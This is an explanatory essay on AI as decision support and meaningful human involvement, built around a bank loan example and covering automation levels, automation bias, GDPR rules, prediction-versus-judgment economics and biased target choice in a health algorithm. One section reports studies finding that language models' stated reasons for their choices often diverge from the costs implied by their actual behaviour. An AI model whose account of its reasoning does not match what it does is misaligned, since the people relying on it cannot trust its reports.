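# AI as decision support and meaningful human involvement in decisions

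## The basic terms and why the distinction matters

In decision support, a person uses a computer system's output but still chooses the outcome. Banks, hospitals, employers and police forces use software this way, and many also run systems that decide cases without human involvement. People disagree about how to classify arrangements in between, where a system produces a score or proposal and a member of staff signs it off. Some people see a forecast as only information, which somebody else then uses well or badly. Others argue that a score is already the decision if everyone who receives it follows it, whatever the organisation calls it. Each view fits some systems, and telling which ones requires a few terms that people often blur in everyday speech.

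### One loan application

A woman applies to a bank for a loan of €10,000. She enters her income, rent and existing debts on a form, and the bank adds her repayment history from a credit bureau. These facts about her are the data, and some of them may be wrong or out of date.

A statistical model compares her data with the records of past borrowers and estimates a 12 per cent probability that she will default (fail to repay). That number is a prediction, meaning an estimate of something unknown. The unknown can be in the present, as when a model estimates whether a tumour is malignant. The prediction does not determine what the bank should do. One bank might lend at that risk and charge more interest, while a more cautious bank would refuse.

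This bank has set a threshold of 10 per cent. A threshold is the score at which the action changes, and where the bank sets it depends on what a repaid loan earns and what a default costs. The software compares the applicant's score of 12 per cent with this threshold and displays "decline" on a loan officer's screen. The output is now a recommendation because it names an action, not only a probability or a fact. It also reflects the bank's appetite for risk, which is not in the applicant's data.

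A decision is the choice of an action or outcome for a case, and it commits someone to that choice. When a loan officer reads a file and refuses the loan, the refusal is the decision, and it commits the bank. The action follows when the bank sends the letter and closes the file. Often only seconds separate the two, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats this gap as the critical window for human oversight. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says real-time oversight matters most because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

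Now suppose that the bank removes the officer and connects the software directly to the system that sends the letters. The model and the word "decline" are unchanged, but the comparison with the threshold now determines the outcome. Whether a system predicts, recommends or decides therefore depends partly on how the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own decisions, has set it up, and can't be determined from the developer's product description alone.

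The EDPS points out that a system that only offers suggestions has already selected which data are relevant and drawn inferences from them. Its output, like the 12 per cent, therefore depends on a series of smaller choices. These shape the case without committing the bank to anything, so they are not yet the decision in the sense used here, but an officer who sees only the final number cannot question them.

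### Where the division of labour comes from

The classic attempt to divide work between people and machines comes from air traffic control. *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (Fitts, ed., 1951), a report for the American Air Navigation Development Board, lists eleven statements about which does what better. In six of them, people are better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. In the other five, machines are better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once. Later writers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better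 at".

Read literally, the list would have the machine do the bank's arithmetic and the officer estimate whether the applicant will repay, since that estimate is an inductive inference from past borrowers. The bank in the example does the opposite. Fitts and his co-authors allowed for such reversals when they conceded that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a rough theory that organisations end up automating the tasks machines do better than people, not as a design manual. They also report a more radical objection from Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who denied that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. On this account, handing a task to a computer changes the person who used to do it, often in ways nobody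 planned. For example, a loan officer who no longer estimates risk may lose the ability to notice when an estimate is off.

Two decades after Fitts, Gorry and Morton (1971) at MIT asked a similar question about managers. *A Framework for Management Information Systems* used Herbert Simon's division of decision-making into three phases. "Intelligence" is noticing that something calls for a decision, "design" is working out the possible courses of action, and "choice" is selecting one. If rules can handle all three, the problem is structured and a computer can take it over. In their example, when stock falls below a set level, the computer uses a formula to work out how much to reorder and places the order automatically. If rules can't handle one or two of the phases, the computer can do the structured part and leave the rest to the manager. Gorry and Morton thought interactive terminals held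 the most promise for these problems. They called the systems for largely unstructured problems "Management Decision Systems". Two years later, Scott Morton's *Decision support systems* (1973) used the name that has lasted.

The word "support" thus originally described problems for which nobody could write down the rule, so software assisted the manager. The loan officer's bank, by contrast, has written the rule and keeps her anyway, perhaps to handle unusual cases, or perhaps because the law or the public expects a person to be there. Much of the later argument about human involvement concerns people in her position.

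The third strand comes from the seabed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms, and described ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book on the field, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system either was automated or was not. Later authors usually print the scale in a condensed form, and four of its levels look like this at the bank:

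| Level | What the computer does | The loan |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | The screen shows "decline"; the officer enters an outcome herself |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The officer clicks "confirm" and the refusal goes out |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | The refusal goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
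| 10 | Decides and acts without the person | The refusal goes out and no officer sees the file |

If the officer does nothing, the application waits at level 5, but at level 6 the refusal goes to the applicant. At level 6, an applicant can therefore be refused because the officer was too busy to step in.

A probability alone has no obvious place on this scale, because the scale concerns proposals for action. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this in 2000 by dividing the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. The bank can then fully automate the analysis and leave the choice to the officer.

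Researchers also hoped that the middle levels would keep operators involved and aware of the situation, an idea that *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored in a dynamic control task. It is doubtful how far such findings carry over to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human-automation interaction, agree with one of the field's own modellers that the frameworks may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained artificial situations to the problems of people who design real systems. The levels remain useful as vocabulary for who may act and when, but they don't specify whether the officer at level 5 reads anything before she clicks.

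### The human in the loop

A "human in the loop" is a person whom an organisation places between a system's output and its effect. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes the usual arrangement, in which the machine suggests a solution and an operator can respond before the final decision. The term describes the person's position in the process, but not how much she knows, how long she has to respond, or whether her employer would back her if she disagreed.

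Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, the officer confirms the refusal even though a payslip in front of her contradicts the income figure in the model. Researchers have observed the effect even among experienced radiologists. The EDPS uses the term more loosely, for accepting any output mainly because a machine produced it, and concludes that a process that relies on such acceptance is in effect automated.

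Wagner uses the term quasi-automation for that kind of process, in which a person is present but only rubber-stamps the result. It overlaps with automation bias, but automation bias is a failing in how someone weighs evidence, whereas quasi-automation can also arise when a clear-headed person has no time. Wagner cites a figure from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Even a sceptical loan officer could not check a payslip that quickly.

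### What depends on the classification

The distinction matters first because legal duties depend on it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions, those taken without meaningful human involvement, where they have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, declined to count a token gesture as human intervention. Wagner, writing about the law as it stood in 2019, acknowledged this limit but complained that a company could avoid the restrictions by putting a person in front of the output. Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on whether the officer's review is more than a token gesture. Some other laws set a lower bar and apply if the output had a material influence, meaning that it affected the decision more than trivially,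 even if a person made the decision.

Liability can also depend on this distinction. Wagner describes police who search air passengers based on an algorithm's estimate of how likely each traveller is to belong to some group of criminals. Officers choose the probability above which they check someone. He argues that an officer will hardly ever ignore a lead, partly because each search also tests whether the system works, though his evidence is thin and comes from conversations with people who know the practice. Yet the officer is personally responsible for a wrongful search, while Wagner found no framework that would hold the software's developers liable for its errors. He objects to the underlying assumption that either a human or a machine must be at fault. He prefers the approach of European aviation law, which does not punish front-line staff for acts in keeping with their training and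 experience unless they are grossly negligent, and under which courts focus more on the organisation.

The classification also matters to the applicant. Scholars have disputed how much of a "right to explanation" the GDPR contains, but Wagner points out that the right, whatever its extent, applies only to automated decisions. An applicant rejected by software may therefore be able to demand a fuller explanation than one rejected by an officer who read the same "decline" off a screen, even though the two refusals can look identical to the applicants.

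The distinction also matters for the work that remains for paid staff. Gorry and Morton watched stock reordering pass from well-paid middle managers to a formula that on average did better on standard items. This didn't worry them, because they expected that for every problem solved, ten more would be waiting for the manager. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) gave a bleaker account, in which automation created more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. The loan officer's job could go either way. She may spend her day on the applications that fit no rule, or she may confirm two hundred refusals in a morning and take the blame for the bad ones. Wagner thought that stricter classification would push employers to choose. If having someone rubber-stamp decisions no longer shielded the company, it could drop the role or give that person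 enough time and training to do it properly.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about these systems often go wrong because people answer one of three questions and believe they have answered another. The questions are whether the output is a prediction, a recommendation or a decision; who makes the decision; and whether that person's involvement is real.

A software company that insists it "only provides a score" has told us what its system produces. A bank that points to the officer's signature on every refusal has told us whom it names as the decision-maker. A critic who finds that officers almost always agree with the system has evidence about whether their involvement is real, but it is not conclusive, because a careful officer with a good model would also agree with it often.

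In 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. The tool predicted risk, but officers chose between custody and a rehabilitation programme. The dispute was over whether the officers had a real part in the decision, since they frequently followed the tool, according to the EDPS. As a precaution, the EDPS advises deployers to presume automation where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to build their oversight accordingly. It does not claim that recommendation systems are automated decision-making systems, and it says it is not offering a legal interpretation.

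The form of the output does not answer the other two questions. At the bank, an output that is just a figure, such as 12 per cent, determines the outcome if a rule refuses everyone above 10 per cent. But an output of "decline" can be only support if the officer works through the file and forms her own view before she sees it.

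## How a prediction becomes a decision

The bank's model estimated the applicant's chance of default at 12 per cent, and the bank refused her application. People who build scoring systems often argue, with good reason, that the prediction and the refusal are separate events and that they are responsible only for the prediction.

### A forecast is only information

A forecast can be right or wrong in a way that a decision can't. If a model gives each of a thousand borrowers a 12 per cent chance of default, it has done well if about 120 of them default and badly if 250 do. A refusal to lend can't be true or false in this way, though it can be unwise, unfair or unlawful. Showing that it is requires a standard that isn't in the repayment records.

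A forecast is also uncertain. A 12 per cent chance of default means that the applicant will probably repay but might not. Whatever the bank does with such forecasts, some of its decisions will turn out badly.

A forecast also doesn't commit anyone to a decision. The applicant could look up the same 12 per cent and decide not to borrow. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), three economists at the University of Toronto, give the fullest statement of this view in *Artificial Intelligence*, where they argue that a prediction has no value unless somebody has a decision to make. One of their examples is Blue J Legal's software, which estimates whether a court would treat a client's trading profits as business income or as capital gains. The company claims 90 per cent accuracy, and a lawyer still decides what to do about the remaining doubt. Similarly, when a car beeps because another vehicle is probably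 in the blind spot, the driver still decides whether to brake, turn or carry on.

A probability contains no information about how bad each error would be. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, give the example of a machine's report that gives a 66.6 per cent chance that a mass on a liver scan is benign, a 33.3 per cent chance that it is malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance that it isn't real. To act on this, a doctor also needs to know how bad it would be to operate on a harmless lump and how bad it would be to leave a cancer untreated. Two doctors can accept the same figures and still disagree about whether to do a biopsy, and more data on liver masses wouldn't settle their disagreement.

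That much is hard to dispute, because a probability only measures how likely something is. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone will then weigh the errors in each case. The argument also rests on the assumption that the developer chose the right thing to predict, and that choice can be wrong too.

### What the economists mean by judgment

Agrawal and colleagues drop textbook decision theory's usual assumption that the decision-maker already knows how good or bad every outcome would be. They call the work of finding these payoffs "judgment" and assume that it takes time and effort. For instance, a bank that sees a suspicious card payment needs an estimate of the chance of fraud, but it also needs to know what it loses by blocking an honest customer or paying a thief.

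Their model has a safe action, which pays the same whatever happens, and a risky action, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. Suppose a farmer asks the bank for a loan to plant a new crop. The bank can leave its money in bonds and earn 10, or lend it. The summer will be wet or dry, with equal probability. Lending will pay either 16 or 0 in a wet summer, and either 16 or 0 in a dry one, but nobody at the bank has yet worked out which. Until someone does, the two payoffs look equally likely in each case.

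| What the bank has | Average payoff | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither forecast nor judgment | 10 | Buys bonds, because lending averages only 8 |
| A perfect weather forecast | 10 | Buys bonds, because it doesn't know what a wet summer would do to the loan |
| Judgment, free and instant | 11.5 | Lends only if the loan pays in both kinds of summer |
| Both | 13 | Lends if the loan pays in the summer that is coming |

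In this example, a perfect forecast has no value by itself. In the model, the safe action pays S, the risky action pays R or r, and v is the chance that the risky action pays R in any given state. With free judgment and a perfect forecast, the average payoff is vR + (1 − v)S, which here is 8 + 5 = 13.

Judgment takes time, though. In each period the decision-maker has a probability λ of working out the payoff, and each period of delay multiplies the eventual payoff by a discount factor δ. On average, the share of the payoff left after the wait is λ/(1 − (1 − λ)δ), or about 91 per cent if λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.9. If the bank has a forecast, thinking about the farmer's loan is worthwhile as long as more than 77 per cent is left, because 77 per cent of 13 is the 10 it could have had from bonds.

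In this version of the model, the bank forgets the payoffs after each decision and has to work them out again for the next case. A bank that makes thousands of similar loans would work them out once, write them down and apply them to every case.

### From a probability to a threshold

Let G be what the bank gains on a repaid loan and L what it loses on a default, and suppose that it neither gains nor loses by refusing. If the probability of default is p, lending brings in (1 − p)G − pL on average. The bank should lend when this is above zero, which rearranges to:

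p < G/(G + L)

Suppose the bank gains €100 on a repaid loan and loses only €900 on a default because it recovers most of the money. The threshold is 100/1,000, or 10 per cent. If better collateral cuts the loss to €400, the threshold becomes 100/500, or 20 per cent.

| | Default costs €900 | Default costs €400 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10% | 20% |
| Average result of lending at 12% | €88 − €108 = −€20 | €88 − €48 = +€40 |
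| Outcome | Refused | Accepted |

The applicant and the prediction are the same in both columns. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so a gain of €1,000 and a loss of €9,000 would also give 10 per cent. The formula assumes that the bank cares only about its average result and that the model's probabilities are accurate. If borrowers with a score of 12 per cent actually default 8 per cent of the time, the rule will turn away people the bank would want.

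The payoffs are also the bank's own. A creditworthy applicant who is refused may lose a car or a job, but G and L don't include that harm unless someone adds it. If the bank counted €125 of harm for every good borrower it turned away, its threshold would rise from 10 per cent to (100 + 125)/(100 + 125 + 900), or 20 per cent, although a default would still cost it €900. Whether the bank counts that harm decides this woman's case, and the bank would still have to make that choice however much it improved the prediction.

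Whoever sets the payoffs or the threshold therefore makes part of the decision. At this bank, that may be a risk committee that met months before she applied, or the developer, if the software came with a cut-off of 10 per cent and nobody at the bank changed it. In medicine, Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologist who reads the scan is the best person to weigh the payoffs, or whether someone later in the patient's care should do it.

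Once someone has fixed the threshold for all cases, the system can decide alone, applying the judgment of the people who wrote the rule. Agrawal and colleagues argue that full automation is possible only if people can specify the desired action for every prediction the system might produce. One of their examples is a credit application, because the choice to accept or reject it is binary. A court has since ruled that a score can itself be a decision.

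### When better prediction makes human judgment worth more

If the bank knows from a forecast that the summer will be wet, nobody has to work out what a dry one would do to the farmer's loan. In the example, a perfect forecast adds 0.4 to the bank's average result if the bank keeps 80 per cent of the payoff after taking time to think, and 1.7 if it keeps 90 per cent. Over this range prediction and judgment are complements, meaning that an improvement in one makes the other more valuable.

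The pattern reverses when judgment becomes very quick. If thinking takes no time, the forecast adds only 1.5, because the bank can study both kinds of summer anyway and makes some of the good loans without it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that prediction and judgment become substitutes above a certain level of efficiency, which is about 92 per cent in this example. They summarize the two as complements as long as judgment isn't too difficult, which leaves out this upper limit.

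Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish judgment that finds hidden opportunities, which make a risky action better than it looks, from judgment that finds hidden costs, which make it worse. Better prediction lowers the value of the first kind and raises the value of the second. Without a forecast, a cautious bank refuses loans by default, so a loan officer can change the outcome only by finding a reason to lend, such as that the applicant would bring in her employer's accounts. With a good forecast, the bank lends to everyone who looks safe, so the officer is now useful for spotting reasons to refuse.

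For an officer who is equally good at both, the net effect is positive only if the possible loss from the risky action, compared with the safe one, is more than twice the possible gain. A bank that stands to lose €900 and gain €100 easily meets that condition. This result depends on starting from a cautious default. If a lender instead starts by approving nearly everyone, finding reasons to refuse is already valuable without a forecast.

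It is less clear what kind of prediction such an officer needs. In the 2018 paper, an officer who is good at spotting hidden costs is better off, under some payoffs, with a system that identifies good prospects more often but less reliably, because her judgment limits the damage from its mistakes. The 2019 chapter reaches the opposite conclusion, that better judgment makes accuracy more valuable than frequency. The models differ, and neither paper tests its result on real decisions. Bryan and Gans (2026) argue in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* that the system that is most accurate on its own is generally not the most valuable, because people combine its predictions with their own checks and with other models. The most accurate model for predicting loan defaults may therefore not be the one that helps a bank's officers most.

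### When full automation becomes worthwhile

Speed is one reason to remove the person. Agrawal and colleagues point out that if a car can predict a collision a fraction of a second sooner than a driver could, it gains little by waiting for the driver to brake. Automating the prediction therefore makes it more useful to automate the response. This argument is weaker for the bank's loan decisions, which can usually wait an hour.

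Another reason is that someone already knows the right action. Agrawal and colleagues imagine the possible situations in order of how often they occur, and speculate about who would handle each:

| Situations | At the bank | Who handles them |
|---|---|---|
| Common | A salaried applicant with a long credit history | The machine, because the bank knows the best action and can write it down |
| Less common, but predictable | A self-employed applicant with income from two countries | A person, who works out the payoffs when the case arises |
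| Rare, with no useful prediction | An applicant with no records at all | The machine, which applies a safe default such as refusal |

Many economists expect people to keep the most complex work, and Gorry and Morton likewise left unstructured problems to the manager. In the table, people instead handle the cases of middling complexity. When nobody can predict the outcome of a strange case, thinking carefully about its payoffs rarely changes the bank's decision, so refusing all such cases costs the bank less. Refusal is "safe" for the bank, but the applicant with no records is turned down because nobody found it worthwhile to think about her case, and she may have more reason than anyone to want a person to look at it.

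Better prediction can leave people with more or fewer cases to decide. If a new model can handle applicants with foreign income, officers gain cases where their judgment is useful. But once they have decided enough of these, the bank can study what they did and codify that as well. Agrawal and colleagues note that each human intervention becomes data from which a machine can learn to predict the next one. They expect this to fail where events are too rare or privacy rules make the data unavailable, and add that workers who are training their own replacements have a reason to sabotage the process.

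The same tool can also automate one person's decision and support another's. Gmail's Smart Reply suggests three replies to an email, and within weeks of becoming a default setting in 2018 it accounted for 10 per cent of replies sent from Gmail. Agrawal and colleagues consider it to fully automate the decision of an executive assistant who drafts replies for someone else to approve. A receptionist who answers her own correspondence, however, still chooses what to send.

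### Why people hand over decisions they could improve

Real officers have hundreds of decisions to think about, not just the one considered so far, and the more decisions an officer oversees, the worse she becomes at each. Agrawal and colleagues include this in their model. They also borrow a distinction between formal and real authority from research on bosses and subordinates. Someone has formal authority if the organisation gives her the right to decide, and real authority if her choice actually determines the outcome.

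Suppose a loan officer has ten large applications and ten small ones, all of which the system recommends approving. Each has a hidden problem that would cost the bank €1,000 on a large loan and €100 on a small one. If she reads only the large files, she spots 80 per cent of their problems and saves €8,000. If she reads all twenty, she has less time for each, spots 60 per cent and saves €6,600. She does better to approve the small loans unread, even though reading any one of them would have improved the decision on that loan.

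In general, the officer reads the cases where judgment is most valuable and leaves the rest to the machine, including some she would have decided better. She keeps formal authority over every case, but the machine has real authority over those she doesn't read. If consequential cases become more common, she narrows her attention further, so she can end up leaving more decisions to the machine when her workload is more complex.

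The officer has sensibly chosen not to look, and no one in the model is lazy or subject to automation bias. An employer who wants her to read every file would have to give her more time or fewer files, because a warning about overreliance wouldn't change the trade-off she faces. The model assumes that she can tell in advance which files deserve attention, and that her judgment is accurate when she uses it. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is a weakness, given what psychologists have found about human bias. The model also counts only the decision-maker's payoffs, so it leaves out how much the €100 loan problem that the officer rationally ignored may matter to a small borrower.

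### Language models that supply reasons

All this rests on a claim that was easier to defend in 2018, when Agrawal and colleagues called judgment uniquely human because no machine could determine the payoffs. But if a bank now gives the woman's file to a large language model and asks what to do, the answer may contain a probability, a paragraph on the dangers of debt and a recommendation to refuse. The system then seems to have supplied the judgment as well as the prediction.

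Some researchers deny that anything has changed. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) treats language models as prediction technology extended to text, and *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a model's "judgment" is only a prediction of likely words, with no values or stakes behind it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), the economists who distinguished prediction from judgment, still treat them as separate parts of a decision in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*. But they have become less definite about who benefits. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, they assume that cognitive tools replace skill in carrying out a task, and allow that some kinds complement judgment while others don't.

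If a model recommends refusing a loan whenever its estimated probability of default is above 10 per cent, then by the formula above it is behaving as if a default costs nine times as much as a repaid loan earns. Researchers can measure this implied threshold whether or not the model really values anything, so that dispute matters less than it seems for someone classifying the system.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how LLMs make decisions about structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They asked each model for the probability of illness and, separately, asked it to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. They then calculated which relative penalties for errors and deferrals would best explain the model's choices. They also asked the model what penalties it was using, and checked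 how often its choices fitted the calculated penalties and how often they fitted the stated ones.

| Model | Choices that fit the costs it stated | Choices that fit the costs inferred from its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit the behaviour, so the low figures for stated costs are more informative. A loan officer who reads a model's account of how it balanced the risks can't assume that its recommendation was based on that balance. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a related gap, in which models had an accurate estimate available, sometimes in their own written output, and still failed to choose the action it supported.

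When Yamin and colleagues put a set of costs in the prompt, the models' implied costs usually moved towards those costs, but some fell short, some overshot and some moved the wrong way. Supplying the true probability of illness made the models' choices more consistent, but it also changed their implied costs, so that they behaved as if the cost of deferring had risen relative to that of a wrong diagnosis. In the economists' model, a better forecast does not change the payoffs. If a bank added a credit score to a language model's prompt, the model could start referring fewer cases to staff without being instructed to.

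Stronger models fit the economists' picture better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether models would follow thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 33 per cent in kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. They expressed each threshold in three equivalent ways: as a probability, as how much worse one error was than the other, and as a bet. Weaker models changed their cut-off with the wording, and often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, came closest to the instructed values, and the wording had little effect on its cut-off.

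For the best models, a single request for a probability also gave researchers over 90 per cent of the predictive power they got from using all of a model's responses to predict its other answers. These were one-off yes-or-no choices, like a simple loan decision. But the probability can vary between runs. In tests on two less capable models, about half of the variation in repeated estimates for the same case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to generate first.

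A bank that asks a language model "should we lend?" gets an answer that depends on a threshold nobody at the bank chose. It can instead ask for the probability of default and apply its own 10 per cent threshold outside the model, so that a manager can inspect and change the payoffs behind that threshold. This works for ordinary applicants, but it doesn't help with a self-employed woman whose income comes from two countries if the bank has never worked out what a loan to her would be worth. Staff are most likely to want the model's advice on files like hers.

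## What a prediction leaves out

A bank with an accurate model and a carefully chosen threshold can still refuse the wrong people if the model estimates something other than what the decision depends on. Asking four questions identifies most of these cases. Does the model predict the right quantity, known as the target? Does the decision require a forecast, or knowledge of what an action would achieve? Does the organisation see outcomes only for people it treated one way? Does acting on the forecast change the outcome? People can answer these questions without reading the model's code, but they need to know what data the developer used and what the organisation does with the output.

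### Is the target the right one?

Even "default" needs a definition. If a developer counts anyone who falls 90 days behind as having defaulted, the model treats a borrower who pays late but in full the same as one who never pays, although the bank loses far more on the second.

The best-known case of a wrong target comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gave people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. At one large academic hospital, the researchers obtained information that outsiders rarely get in full: the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, and the later health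 records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients enrolled between 2013 and 2015.

The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted their medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. However, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat patients. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input. At the score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black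 patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on enrolment with a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

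They also trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the target, and looked at the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
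| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of the three outcomes as the target, and each model predicted the other two reasonably well. Yet the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Standard accuracy tests would not have caught the problem, because they compare a model with its own target. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured quantity.

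Review by doctors didn't make up for the wrong target either. Doctors considered patients above the 55th percentile and could enrol them, and 19.2 per cent of the people enrolled in the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9 per cent.

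The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When it worked with the researchers to change the prediction target to one that combined health with cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell by 84 per cent, from 48,772 to 7,758. This is encouraging because the change didn't require a new statistical technique. But the test used existing records to measure who would have got help, so it couldn't show whether anyone's health improved.

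*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A reviewer can write down what the decision is for, find the exact column of data the developer trained the model to predict, and look for people who would rank high by one and low by the other. At the hospital, these were sick people who rarely saw a doctor.

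### Does the decision need a forecast or an effect?

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes decisions that require only a prediction from those that depend on what an action would cause. A policymaker who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work needs to know only how likely rain is. Another, who faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The paper argues that economists had concentrated on causal questions and neglected the many policy decisions that require only a prediction.

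In their notation, slightly simplified, X is the action, Y is the outcome and π is the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of a small change in the action on the payoff is:

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the direct value of the action. An umbrella's direct value depends on how much it rains, so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the value of the action's effect on the outcome, and calculating it requires the causal effect ∂Y/∂X. This term is zero for an umbrella because an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. A rain dance has no value apart from any rain it brings, so its first term is zero.

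Kleinberg and colleagues' practical example was hip and knee replacement among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for someone who dies soon afterwards. Of the 98,090 patients in their sample who had a replacement in 2010, 4.2 per cent died between one and twelve months later. They used 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims to predict these deaths, and 24.2 per cent of the patients in the riskiest tenth died in that period. They calculated that giving those patients' operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk would have avoided 10,512 futile operations across Medicare in a year. It would also have postponed surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived. A mortality forecast cannot settle whether that is a good trade, because that is a question of judgment in the economists' sense.

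The researchers had to take some care to keep even this example an umbrella problem. They left out deaths in the first month, since the surgery itself might have caused them. They also considered whether the riskiest patients stood to gain the most from a new joint, and found that signs of need, such as doctor visits for joint pain, didn't vary significantly with predicted risk.

At the bank, deciding whether to make a loan on fixed terms is close to an umbrella problem. But suppose that the bank later offers a three-month payment holiday to borrowers in difficulty and can afford only one:

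| | Chance of default without the holiday | Chance of default with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower A | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| Borrower B | 20% | 8% | 12 points |

A perfect risk model ranks borrower A as the most likely to default, but a payment holiday helps borrower B six times as much. The bank can't learn this from the default forecast, however accurate it is. It has to compare similar borrowers who did and didn't get a holiday, ideally by assigning the holidays at random.

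The hospital had the same problem, as well as the wrong target. As Obermeyer and colleagues point out, finding the patients who would benefit most from a programme is a causal question. Health systems turned it into a prediction problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would also benefit most. That may be roughly true, but an extra appointment may not help some very sick people, and a better forecast of their needs wouldn't reveal that.

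### Does the organisation see only some of the outcomes?

A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it lends to her. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes are available as "labels" for a model to learn from.

Suppose 100 self-employed people apply for loans, and officers lend to the 20 whose businesses they know personally. One of the 20 defaults, so the default rate in the bank's records is 5 per cent. If 24 of the other 80 would also have defaulted, the rate for all 100 would have been 25 per cent. A model without the officers' knowledge would estimate 5 per cent for everyone, and would appear accurate when the bank tested it on past loans. The bank would discover the error only after replacing its officers and lending to all 100.

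The opposite error is also possible and can last longer. If the bank refuses everyone with foreign income because it overestimates their risk, it never collects the repayments that would prove it wrong. It can get that evidence by lending to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, though some of those loans will go bad.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) became a standard reference on bail because a court can't easily release defendants at random. American judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. The researchers had records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained a model to predict what a defendant would do if released. Nobody knows what the defendants whom judges jailed would have done if released. A judge may also have jailed someone because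 of something she saw in the courtroom that isn't in the records, and an algorithm that recommends releasing that person could then seem better than it is.

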